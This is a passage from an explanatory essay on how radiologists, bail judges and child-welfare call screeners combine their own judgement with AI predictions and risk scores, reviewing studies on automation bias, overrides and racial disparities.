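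The patient's history improves radiologists' probability estimates by less than one percentage point. One reason may be that the measure covers findings such as a patch, which a radiologist can mostly see in the image. A cough helps to explain what the patch is, but the measure doesn't count that. However, the history's effect was no larger when Agarwal and colleagues included the more specific conditions (0.002, from an average distance of 0.085). Most of these conditions are rare, so a radiologist can rule them out for most patients without any history.

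The AI's lack of benefit is harder to explain, because the AI itself did well. Agarwal and colleagues found that it gave a patient with a condition a higher probability than a patient without it 85% of the time, outperforming 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own probability reached 88%. Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to it, so they weren't ignoring it. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had first read these X-rays at Stanford, and the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

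### How much depends on the panel

A biopsy or other definitive test would be a better standard than a panel, but most of these conditions have no such test. Where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious.

Comparing participants with the panel may overstate the history's benefit, however, because the panel's members had read it. Participants who had read the same notes would tend to agree with the panel more, whether or not the notes made them more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a standard based on other participants who had seen only the X-ray, and the benefit disappeared. That standard has the opposite bias, since it counts anything a radiologist learned from the history as a mistake. With a standard based on participants who had seen the history, the benefit rose to 0.014. The benefit was statistically significant in three of six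 such checks. It is reasonable to believe the history helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The AI's ranking changes even more, falling from the 78th percentile to the 43rd when the standard is the average answer of other participants who had the history. The AI may therefore match the answers of five specialists in New York better than most radiologists do without being better than most at diagnosis. If it is only average, its failure to help radiologists is less surprising. But even by that standard, they would have reached the 63rd percentile if they had combined its predictions properly with their own.

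### Combining two readings of one image

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine evidence. It works with odds: 1 to 1 is a probability of 50%, and 4 to 1 is 80%. A radiologist has some odds in mind after reading the X-ray, and the AI's prediction should multiply them by a factor. This factor is the probability of getting such a prediction for a patient with the condition, divided by the probability of getting it for a patient without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

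log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(own odds)

Here *b* is the weight the radiologist gives the AI, and *d* is the weight they give their own reading. Both should be 1. In this model, automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means that *b* is larger.

The radiologist can also get the AI's factor wrong. Both examined the same X-ray, so if both reacted to the same pale patch, the AI's prediction partly repeats evidence the radiologist has already counted. The correct factor leaves out the repeated part. Agarwal and colleagues call the mistake of treating the two readings as independent "signal dependence neglect".

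In an invented example, a radiologist thinks a patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply those odds by 4. But the AI and the radiologist are using the same X-ray, and after allowing for that, the prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
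|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.5 | 60% |
| As independent evidence, with full weight | 4 | 80% |
| As independent evidence, with half weight | 2 | 67% |

Halving the weight halves the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of 4. In this example, the two mistakes partly cancel out, because giving the AI too little weight brings the radiologist back towards the correct answer.

Overlap can also reverse the meaning of a prediction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one of them a probability of 40%. On its own, this is bad news, because it is much higher than 15%. But the radiologist has already put the probability at 50% after looking at the image. If the AI usually gives more than 40% to images that look this suspicious, its prediction is mildly reassuring and should lower the radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence will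 raise the estimate instead.

### What the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI. They calculated a radiologist's "own odds" from the probability the radiologist gave without the AI. To estimate the correct answer, they trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities together. Finally, they looked for the weights that best explained the probabilities the radiologists gave after seeing the AI's prediction.

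In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treat the AI as independent evidence, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. With these weights, the radiologist in the invented example would arrive at 59%, which is almost exactly right because the two mistakes nearly cancel out. If that radiologist learned to trust the AI fully but kept making the other mistake, the answer would rise to 80%. Training that only encourages doctors to rely more on software could therefore make their decisions worse.

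The two mistakes also differ in the harm they can do. A radiologist who only gave the AI too little weight would move in the right direction and stop too soon, so the AI could never make the decision worse. Treating overlapping evidence as independent can move the radiologist too far or in the wrong direction. The experiment contained readings of each kind:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance with the AI |
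|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not exaggerated | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, exaggerated | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI's average effect was about zero because a large benefit in a quarter of the readings was nearly cancelled by a smaller harm in the rest. The AI helped most when the probability it gave was close to zero, and did harm when that probability was in the middle of the range. In those cases, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates when correctly combining them with the AI's would have lowered them.

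The evidence for ignored overlap is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Some people give extreme probabilities on a slider and others cautious ones, so Agarwal and colleagues also adjusted each radiologist's answers to match how often the panel found the condition. The weights were then nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The version in which radiologists ignored the overlap still fitted much better than the alternatives. But the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they don't claim to know why radiologists made the mistake. Some may have wrongly believed that the AI was reacting to details they hadn't seen.

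### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists can't combine the two readings correctly, Agarwal and colleagues propose that hospitals mostly stop asking them to. The AI would process every X-ray first. Depending on its probability, the hospital would then let the AI decide alone, send the case to a radiologist without the prediction, or send it to a radiologist with the prediction. It would choose whichever option had the lowest expected cost:

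expected cost = *m* × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

Here *m* is the cost in dollars of missing a condition. A false alarm counts as half an error because the radiologists' recommendations implied that it was about half as bad as a miss. Reading a case costs $10 of a radiologist's time, and the AI costs nothing.

For pale patches in the lung, the AI would decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, but never more than 51%, and they would read most of these without the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the split between AI and radiologists with the fewest errors would reduce errors and save about $4.90 a case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated these results from the experiment's data and did not test the arrangement in a hospital.

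The proposal has a drawback when the patient's history matters, because the AI's probability determines who reads the X-ray and is based on the image alone. One real note in the experiment described a 55-year-old man with vomiting and chest discomfort, whose doctor was worried about a collapsed lung or a perforated organ. A radiologist who reads this note knows to look closely for escaped air. CheXpert would give the same probability if the note mentioned only a routine check. If that probability is low, the AI may handle the case alone, without the information in the note.

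Results can still be better on average despite this loss. When the AI's probability was below 20%, the AI alone agreed with the panel more closely than radiologists who had its prediction did. But an average over hundreds of patients can hide a serious mistake in the few whose notes contain the deciding fact, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report results for such patients separately. The division also covers one condition at a time, so a hospital wouldn't save much if the AI ruled out a patch in the lung and a radiologist still had to check the same X-ray for broken ribs.

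A nurse or doctor could still use the history by reading the notes first and sending worrying cases to a radiologist, whatever probability the AI gives, although the experiment did not test this. Alternatively, the radiologist could read the X-ray and history without the AI, and a formula could combine the two probabilities. This is the combination that scored 88%. It keeps the contextual information but saves no time. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that radiologists might change what they report once they know a formula will adjust it, for example by exaggerating a concern to make sure it counts.

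### Differences between radiologists

With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. If a hospital could identify those radiologists beforehand, it could give the AI only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to do this with 140 of the participants and 15 diagnostic tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3. Years of experience, specialising in the chest and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. A lack of variety among the radiologists doesn't explain this, because their experience ranged from 1 to 45 years and 73 of the 136 who answered the survey had used AI tools before (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*).

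Yu and colleagues found no significant association between radiologists' skill without the AI and their improvement with it when they measured the two on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, and the association was strong. But a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without the AI will probably do better on them the next time, with or without help, and reusing those cases makes this recovery look like a benefit of the AI.

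Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the question with all 227 radiologists and also considered their calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated by this measure. Average accuracy over the 15 tasks was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI than equally calibrated colleagues, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues.

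Martin's average gain of half a point doesn't contradict the result of about zero in the main experiment, because he counted right and wrong answers on 15 tasks rather than measuring distances on two. The finding about calibration makes sense, since people who know how often they are right can better judge when to accept advice. But it is an association, and neither it nor the association with accuracy was significant when Martin restricted the analysis to 140 radiologists, using a list that came with Yu and colleagues' code. Calibration seems worth testing further, but it is too early to use it to choose radiologists.

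The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more than these differences. Yu and colleagues found that when the prediction was less than 20 points from the correct probability, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points, although this group had only 371 answers. The radiologists could not reliably recognise a bad prediction, even though half of their readings came with a patient history that the AI lacked.

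Results from other studies differ on who benefits. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, which used readings from 2023, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3% with an AI assistant. The overall change was not significant, and the least experienced radiologists gained most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of research on three-dimensional breast scans, reports no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists.

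### More practice with the tool

The participants had little time to become familiar with CheXpert. They watched a video, read how well it had performed in earlier research and looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether more training or longer experience would help radiologists use it better.

Radiologists change how they use such software over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Individual radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them.

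This could mean that the radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, which may have left less time for disagreement. Patient mortality did not change. Later scans provide a partial check on the radiologists' overrides. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots.

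### Software that reads the history too

CheXpert's developers used only images partly because American privacy law requires somebody to check written records by hand before researchers can use them for training. The AI had no patient history, so it lacked everything the radiologists learned from the notes. Radiologists would have less to add if the software also processed the notes.

Software that uses the patient's history would also overlap more with the radiologist's own reading. Suppose a radiologist reads about a persistent cough and raises their estimate of the probability of pneumonia, then sees a high prediction from software that has already factored in the cough. A radiologist who treats that prediction as independent evidence counts both the cough and the patch on the X-ray twice. Better software could make this mistake more common unless it shows the radiologist which facts it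 used.

Newer systems write whole reports instead of giving probabilities. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited reports drafted by a system called Janus-Pro-CXR, while others wrote their own reports on the same patients. In 52.7% of comparisons, most of the expert evaluators preferred the report written with AI, and the junior radiologists with drafts finished 21.5% faster. A senior radiologist then revised every report before the hospital used it. The comparison measures the benefit of having a draft, so it can't show whether the junior radiologists noticed when a draft had missed something in the patient's history.

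## Bail decisions: judges who override a risk score

Agarwal and colleagues had to compare radiologists with a panel of specialists because most of the conditions had no definitive test. Bail decisions have a clearer outcome. A judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial, and researchers can check whether those who go home come to court and whether they are arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used these outcomes to test whether judges improve on a risk score when they override it.

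### The score and the judge's report

The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. The law there directs judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends.

The software assigns points based on the defendant's age, earlier arrests and convictions, current and pending charges, and whether the defendant is already on probation, parole or pretrial release. The points produce two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommends detention if the new-arrest rating is 6, as it was in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins.

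The judge gets a report with the ratings, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also includes details the score leaves out, such as a full description of the charges, the defendant's address, race and gender, and any warnings from a court officer. In one example, the software recommended releasing a homeless defendant with in-person check-ins. The officer advised against it, noting a threat to other people, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges.

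Judges may override the software for any reason. They did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention. They generally decide from the report, before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The defendant then appears by video for a hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. So these judges had some contextual information in writing, but they rarely asked questions, which is what would have helped Weiner's doctors.

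### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Some judges in the city released just over 70% of defendants, while others released more than 95%. A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply from being willing to release riskier defendants, so raw misconduct rates don't measure how well a judge predicts who is risky.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

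effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The difference is zero if a judge overrides the software only because its designers were too strict, but agrees with how it ranks defendants by risk. It is positive if the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the score does, and negative if the judge ranks them more accurately.

Nobody can directly observe the algorithm's misconduct rate, because it would have released some people whom the judge detained, and a person in jail can't miss court or commit a crime in the city. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper that the bail study builds on. Ignoring the detained defendants could make the algorithm look better than it is. For example, if a judge detains one of two defendants with low risk scores after reading that he threatened a witness,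 the data will include only the safer defendant's behavior.

The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on how detained people would have behaved if released, which is unknown. The share is 0% if all of them would have committed misconduct and 98% if none would have.

To fill the gap, Angelova and colleagues relied on judges' rotating court shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges is close to random, so the judges see similar defendants. The researchers took everyone with a score at or below some cutoff, such as everyone recommended for release. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing.

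For defendants recommended for release, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%. Repeating this with other cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%, which covers the range of the judges' release rates.

### How the judges did

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release (standard error 0.5). About 159 of every 1,000 defendants the judges released committed misconduct, whereas about 135 of every 1,000 chosen by the algorithm would have, so the overrides led to about 24 more cases per 1,000 releases.

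Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the working paper. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they report the same 90% and 10% and again conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

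A rough calculation from the working paper's averages shows where the loss arose. The last two misconduct rates are estimates because the people they cover stayed in jail.

| Software's recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of defendants | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 74% | 14% |
| Detain | Released | 9% | 29% |
| Release | Detained | 10% | about 10% |
| Detain | Detained | 7% | about 8% |

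The judges detained low-scoring people who would have committed misconduct about 10% of the time, and in their place released people who did so 29% of the time. The judges would have matched the algorithm if the rate among the low-scoring people they detained had been about 27%.

The last row is hard to believe. It implies that people whom both the software and the judge thought too risky would have behaved better than those whom both thought safe. The figure comes from an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, with a standard error of 1.0. The comparison with chance uses the same estimate, because defendants released at random would have that misconduct rate whatever share the court released. If the people in the last row would have behaved like the high-scoring defendants whom judges released, the rate for everyone would be about 16.3%,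 and the average judge would do slightly better than chance.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more certain than the finding that most did worse than a random draw. The 90% estimate for the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, and a version of the method that relied less on extrapolation still gave at least 87%. The 69% estimate for the random draw has a standard error of 14 points.

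This is consistent with older research showing that statistical formulas often predict better than experts. But the score was working normally throughout, so the study can't show whether the judges would have overridden a wrong score, as some child-welfare staff did.

### What the better judges used

The differences between judges were too consistent to be just luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges rated one point worse on the earlier half did about 0.7 points worse on the later one. They found no significant link between a judge's performance and experience, gender, race, politics or how often the judge overrode the software. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but with eight characteristics tested, one such result could easily arise by chance.

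The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10%, so the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contains judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contains everyone else, so it may include some judges who also did worse. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

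Both groups used the information in the score in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's decisions from that information alone. If the judges had decided as the program predicted, both groups would have done slightly worse than the algorithm, by almost the same amount. The stronger group actually did better than predicted, and the weaker group did worse. Part of this difference arose because the researchers had sorted the judges by the same outcomes. Still, it suggests that contextual information helped some judges and misled others.

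The researchers looked for that information in several places. In the reports, the weaker judges gave more weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted misconduct poorly, and less weight to the court officer's warnings, which predicted it better. The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they considered when deciding whether to require money for release. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

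The judges' decisions partly match these answers. The stronger group was 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. The weaker group was 10 points more likely to set money bail. A judge who sets money bail has to guess what the defendant can afford, because the report doesn't include that information. Conditions about mental health were hardly more common in the stronger group.

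Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The reports contained most of what the judges knew, but adding details from them to the prediction program explained almost none of the stronger group's advantage. The stronger judges may have combined details in ways the program missed. Or they may have predicted no better but reduced misconduct after release through drug treatment and supervision, if those measures work.

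Which information is contextual also depends on the software. Kentucky's risk score gave two points for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, something the stronger judges in the mid-Atlantic city had to consider for themselves. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding such facts to the algorithm. That would work for facts a court officer can record for every defendant, but not for a circumstance that matters in only one case.

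### A violent arrest in another case

Judges sometimes hear a case in which someone on pretrial release has been rearrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape. Usually a different judge released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the case has little bearing on the next defendant.

Release rates nevertheless fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, then returned to normal. They fell by 5.6 points in the weaker group and rose by 0.2 points in the stronger group. Most of the additional people detained had low risk scores, and misconduct among those released barely changed. The release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

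This is the study's clearest example of judges reacting to the wrong information. The evidence that the stronger judges avoided this mistake is weaker. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is only borderline significant.

### Whether judges had other aims

The method counts a judge as less accurate if more of the people they release miss court or are arrested again. A judge with other goals might accept that result. Angelova and colleagues tested several such explanations.

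The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes. This matters because a judge might tolerate missed court dates to prevent violence. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

A willingness to accept more misconduct for the sake of racial fairness can't explain the weaker group's results, because the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones. About a third of the judges did produce a smaller gap than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

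Finally, judges might favour certain kinds of defendant for reasons the law doesn't allow. The researchers repeated the analysis by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. These tests can cover only recorded characteristics. A judge who releases a woman because nobody else can look after her children may know exactly how risky she is, but the study would count any later misconduct against that judge's skill. The method is reasonable for bail decisions in this city because the law there forbids such reasoning. It would suit sentencing less well, because judges may legitimately pursue several aims when they sentence.

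### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can also change a judge's decision even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant. Albright (2025) studied this in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Court officers there described cases to judges by phone and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The risk level came from 12 questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*.

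In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but the way risk was calculated stayed the same. About 90% of defendants were in those two categories, but judges had been releasing only about a third of them without money bail. After the law, that share rose by 15 percentage points, an increase of about half, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

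The recommendation did not cause all of this change, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already considering it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily have identified as low risk without software.

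Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a detained person would have been harmless. Albright told McKay that after the new law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The data show that the recommendation changed decisions, but they don't measure blame. Judges who departed from it had to give a reason, even if only "flight risk", and some may have followed it to avoid the bother. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default, with some disadvantage to departing from it, which could cover both blame and the bother of giving a reason. Another version of Albright's abstract refers more broadly to recommendations "changing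 the cost of certain decisions".

Fear of blame could also explain why judges became harsher after a violent arrest in another case. Albright points out that such a crime may bring more public scrutiny of lenient judges. If so, the judges would be protecting themselves rather than misjudging the next defendant, and teaching them to ignore irrelevant events wouldn't help much.

Fear of blame may therefore stop an operator from acting on contextual information, even when the operator is right. A judge who knows that a high-scoring defendant has just started drug treatment has a good reason to release him, but will be more exposed to criticism if he is arrested again than if the software had recommended release. That fear doesn't decide every case, since judges in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half of the people whom the software recommended detaining. But those releases included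 many bad overrides, so the judges who were willing to risk blame didn't necessarily have good reasons to.

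## Child-welfare screening: staff who faced wrong scores

The judges in the bail study were overriding a score that worked normally, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave staff at a child-welfare hotline many wrong risk scores. Researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them check whether the staff had followed the wrong ones.

Teachers, relatives and others call the hotline when they suspect somebody is neglecting or mistreating a child. The county must investigate reports of bodily injury or sexual abuse. It may investigate or dismiss other reports, such as those about unsanitary homes. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) describes these other reports as harder to judge. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records and recommends what to do, and a supervisor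 makes the final decision.

Since August 2016, both have also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version estimated the risk that the county would place each child outside the home and the risk that somebody would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score of any child in the report. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

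The tool calculates the score from county records on everyone named in the report. In the first version, these records covered age and other personal details, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health. It did not use anything the caller said. In 2018, the developers added broad categories of allegation, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", but these categories can't show that the caller is a parent in a custody battle.

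### Families whose history disappeared

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's inputs. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Mrs Hart's software also lacked information because it never received the visiting nurse's note, but the screening tool's designers had intended it to have the family's history.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports that the county received up to December 2017. Suppose two families both had a 13 on the screen, but one should have had an 18. A screener who relied only on the displayed score would treat them alike, while one who also used other information would be more likely to recommend investigating the family whose score should have been 18.

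The staff did treat such families differently. These are the results for displayed scores from 11 to 15:

| Displayed score | Reports investigated | Investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Staff decisions changed when the tool arrived, which suggests that staff were not ignoring it, though ignoring it could have produced much the same pattern. They investigated 58% of the reports whose correct score called for a flag before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no change in policy or in the kinds of calls that would explain the increase.

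In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) describe the errors more fully. Among 10,946 reports, the displayed score was too low in 53%, correct in 22% and too high in 24%, though most errors were small. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it. Staff investigated those 1,958 reports about as often as the ones that were correctly flagged.

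The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker, because the flag wrongly appeared on only 41 reports. In the 2020 analysis, staff investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. But when Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the flag (p = 0.02, which missed their threshold of 0.01). Both results could be true if staff only partly discounted wrong flags, which would be a mild form of automation bias.

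### What the recalculated scores can't show

In these studies, a "correct" score is the one the tool would have given without the fault, and it can still be wrong about the family. For example, a correctly calculated score might be high because of a father who no longer has any contact with the child, and the comparison would still treat it as right. The studies therefore test whether staff compensated for lost records, which is easier to measure than whether they noticed circumstances that no database contained.

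The fault also didn't affect families at random, because a query that wrongly returns zero only affects families with a history. After Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the correct score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were still 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A lower score can hardly have encouraged staff to investigate, so these families probably differed in ways that the correct score didn't capture.

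The recalculation may have made the staff look more successful than they were. Records change as a case develops, for example when the county identifies a different person as the perpetrator. An investigation could add damaging facts to the record and so raise the recalculated score, which would make the original score look too low. The researchers think such changes had much less effect than the zeros, but they could not reproduce the fault to separate the two effects.

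When staff investigate a report, a caseworker visits the family and may offer services. Caseworkers don't see the score, so their decisions are a useful check on the screeners'. But the outcomes also have a gap, because nobody makes this check when the county dismisses a report. This is the selective labels problem from the bail study. The figures suggest that many investigations of families with low displayed scores were justified, but they can't show how many children staff left in danger by dismissing a report.

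Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) tried to fill this gap in an evaluation for the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They counted a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. That is a weak test, because a child may be in danger for two months without anyone calling.

### What screeners learned from the calls

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. The fault was in the past by then, and the staff described cases in which they thought the score itself had missed something.

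In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because the tool counted the father's records. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff decided to investigate.

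Some families had high scores because separated parents kept reporting each other. Each call added to the family's history, and screeners believed that enough calls would produce a high score whatever the allegation. The tool only counts the reports, but a screener who has spoken to the people involved may recognise that the parents are feuding.

These are good examples of contextual information, and staff needed common sense about jail, visits and custody battles to use it. But the interviews can't show that the overrides were right, because a feuding parent may still be telling the truth about a child in danger.

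The screeners also had to guess what the score already included. The county told them little about the formula because its administrators feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff worked out what they could by comparing scores and making small changes to a report, but some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, they believed that naming more people always raised the score, when a larger number of children lowered it. A screener with a mistaken idea of the formula may correct for something the tool has already taken into account, or for an effect that doesn't exist.

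Staff can also cite the software's lack of context as a convenient reason to dismiss an unwelcome score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores, attributed disagreements with the algorithm to its lack of contextual knowledge, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. That explanation for the disagreements may often have been true, but caseworkers could have given it even when the score was right.

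### Why these staff could correct the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered most that staff could still see the original records. The queries had failed only for the tool, so a screener who looked up the family would find the history missing from the score. The order of the work probably helped too. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that she researched the family first and then guessed the score, so, as in the blood bank, she worked on the case herself before seeing the software's response.

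Most of the wrong scores were also too low, which was the easier error to correct because staff could investigate without special permission. Investigating was the safer choice for anyone worried about blame, since a dismissed report can end with an injured child. Dismissing a report whose score was too high was harder, because the flag meant that the supervisor had to approve the dismissal and, by the time of the interviews, also write an explanation. So the staff's success with scores that were too low doesn't show that they would do equally well at protecting families from needless investigations.

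Their authority to disagree was limited in practice. Staff knew that an analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and some admitted to following high scores against their own judgement to avoid overriding too often. One screener claimed that the score had never changed her recommendation. Then, while a researcher watched, she changed her recommendation from dismissing a report to investigating it, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to trigger the flag.

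A supervisor's review gave each report a second reader, and colleagues in the open office also discussed puzzling scores. It's hard to tell how many errors these checks caught, because the data record the final decision but not who changed it. The reviews were also short. The two supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes.

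Among reports that should have had the flag, staff investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was roughly right or more than 12 points too low. This suggests that they were judging the family from the records and the call more than spotting wrong numbers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they didn't. Staff could repeatedly make up for wrong scores without realising that the software was broken.

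### Racial disparities

Staff also reduced the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. They investigated 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of other reports, a gap of 9 percentage points, according to Fogliato and colleagues. If the county had instead investigated the same number of reports by choosing those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

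Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a companion to the interviews. GroupLens' blog post of the same name (2022) quotes a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". When the county supplied updated data, the researchers repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* (2022), and the main finding held.

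The comparison is open to criticism because the county never let the tool decide alone. The gap was also 9 points before the county introduced the tool, so staff kept it from widening but didn't narrow it. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score more closely for one group than the other, and attribute the smaller gap to other information that staff used. The smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate, since nobody knows what investigating the dismissed families would have found.

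Software can also reduce disparities in staff decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child-protection algorithm, found that giving workers access to the score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. The two results are compatible because staff and software can each correct some of the other's mistakes.

### The tool and its staff since then

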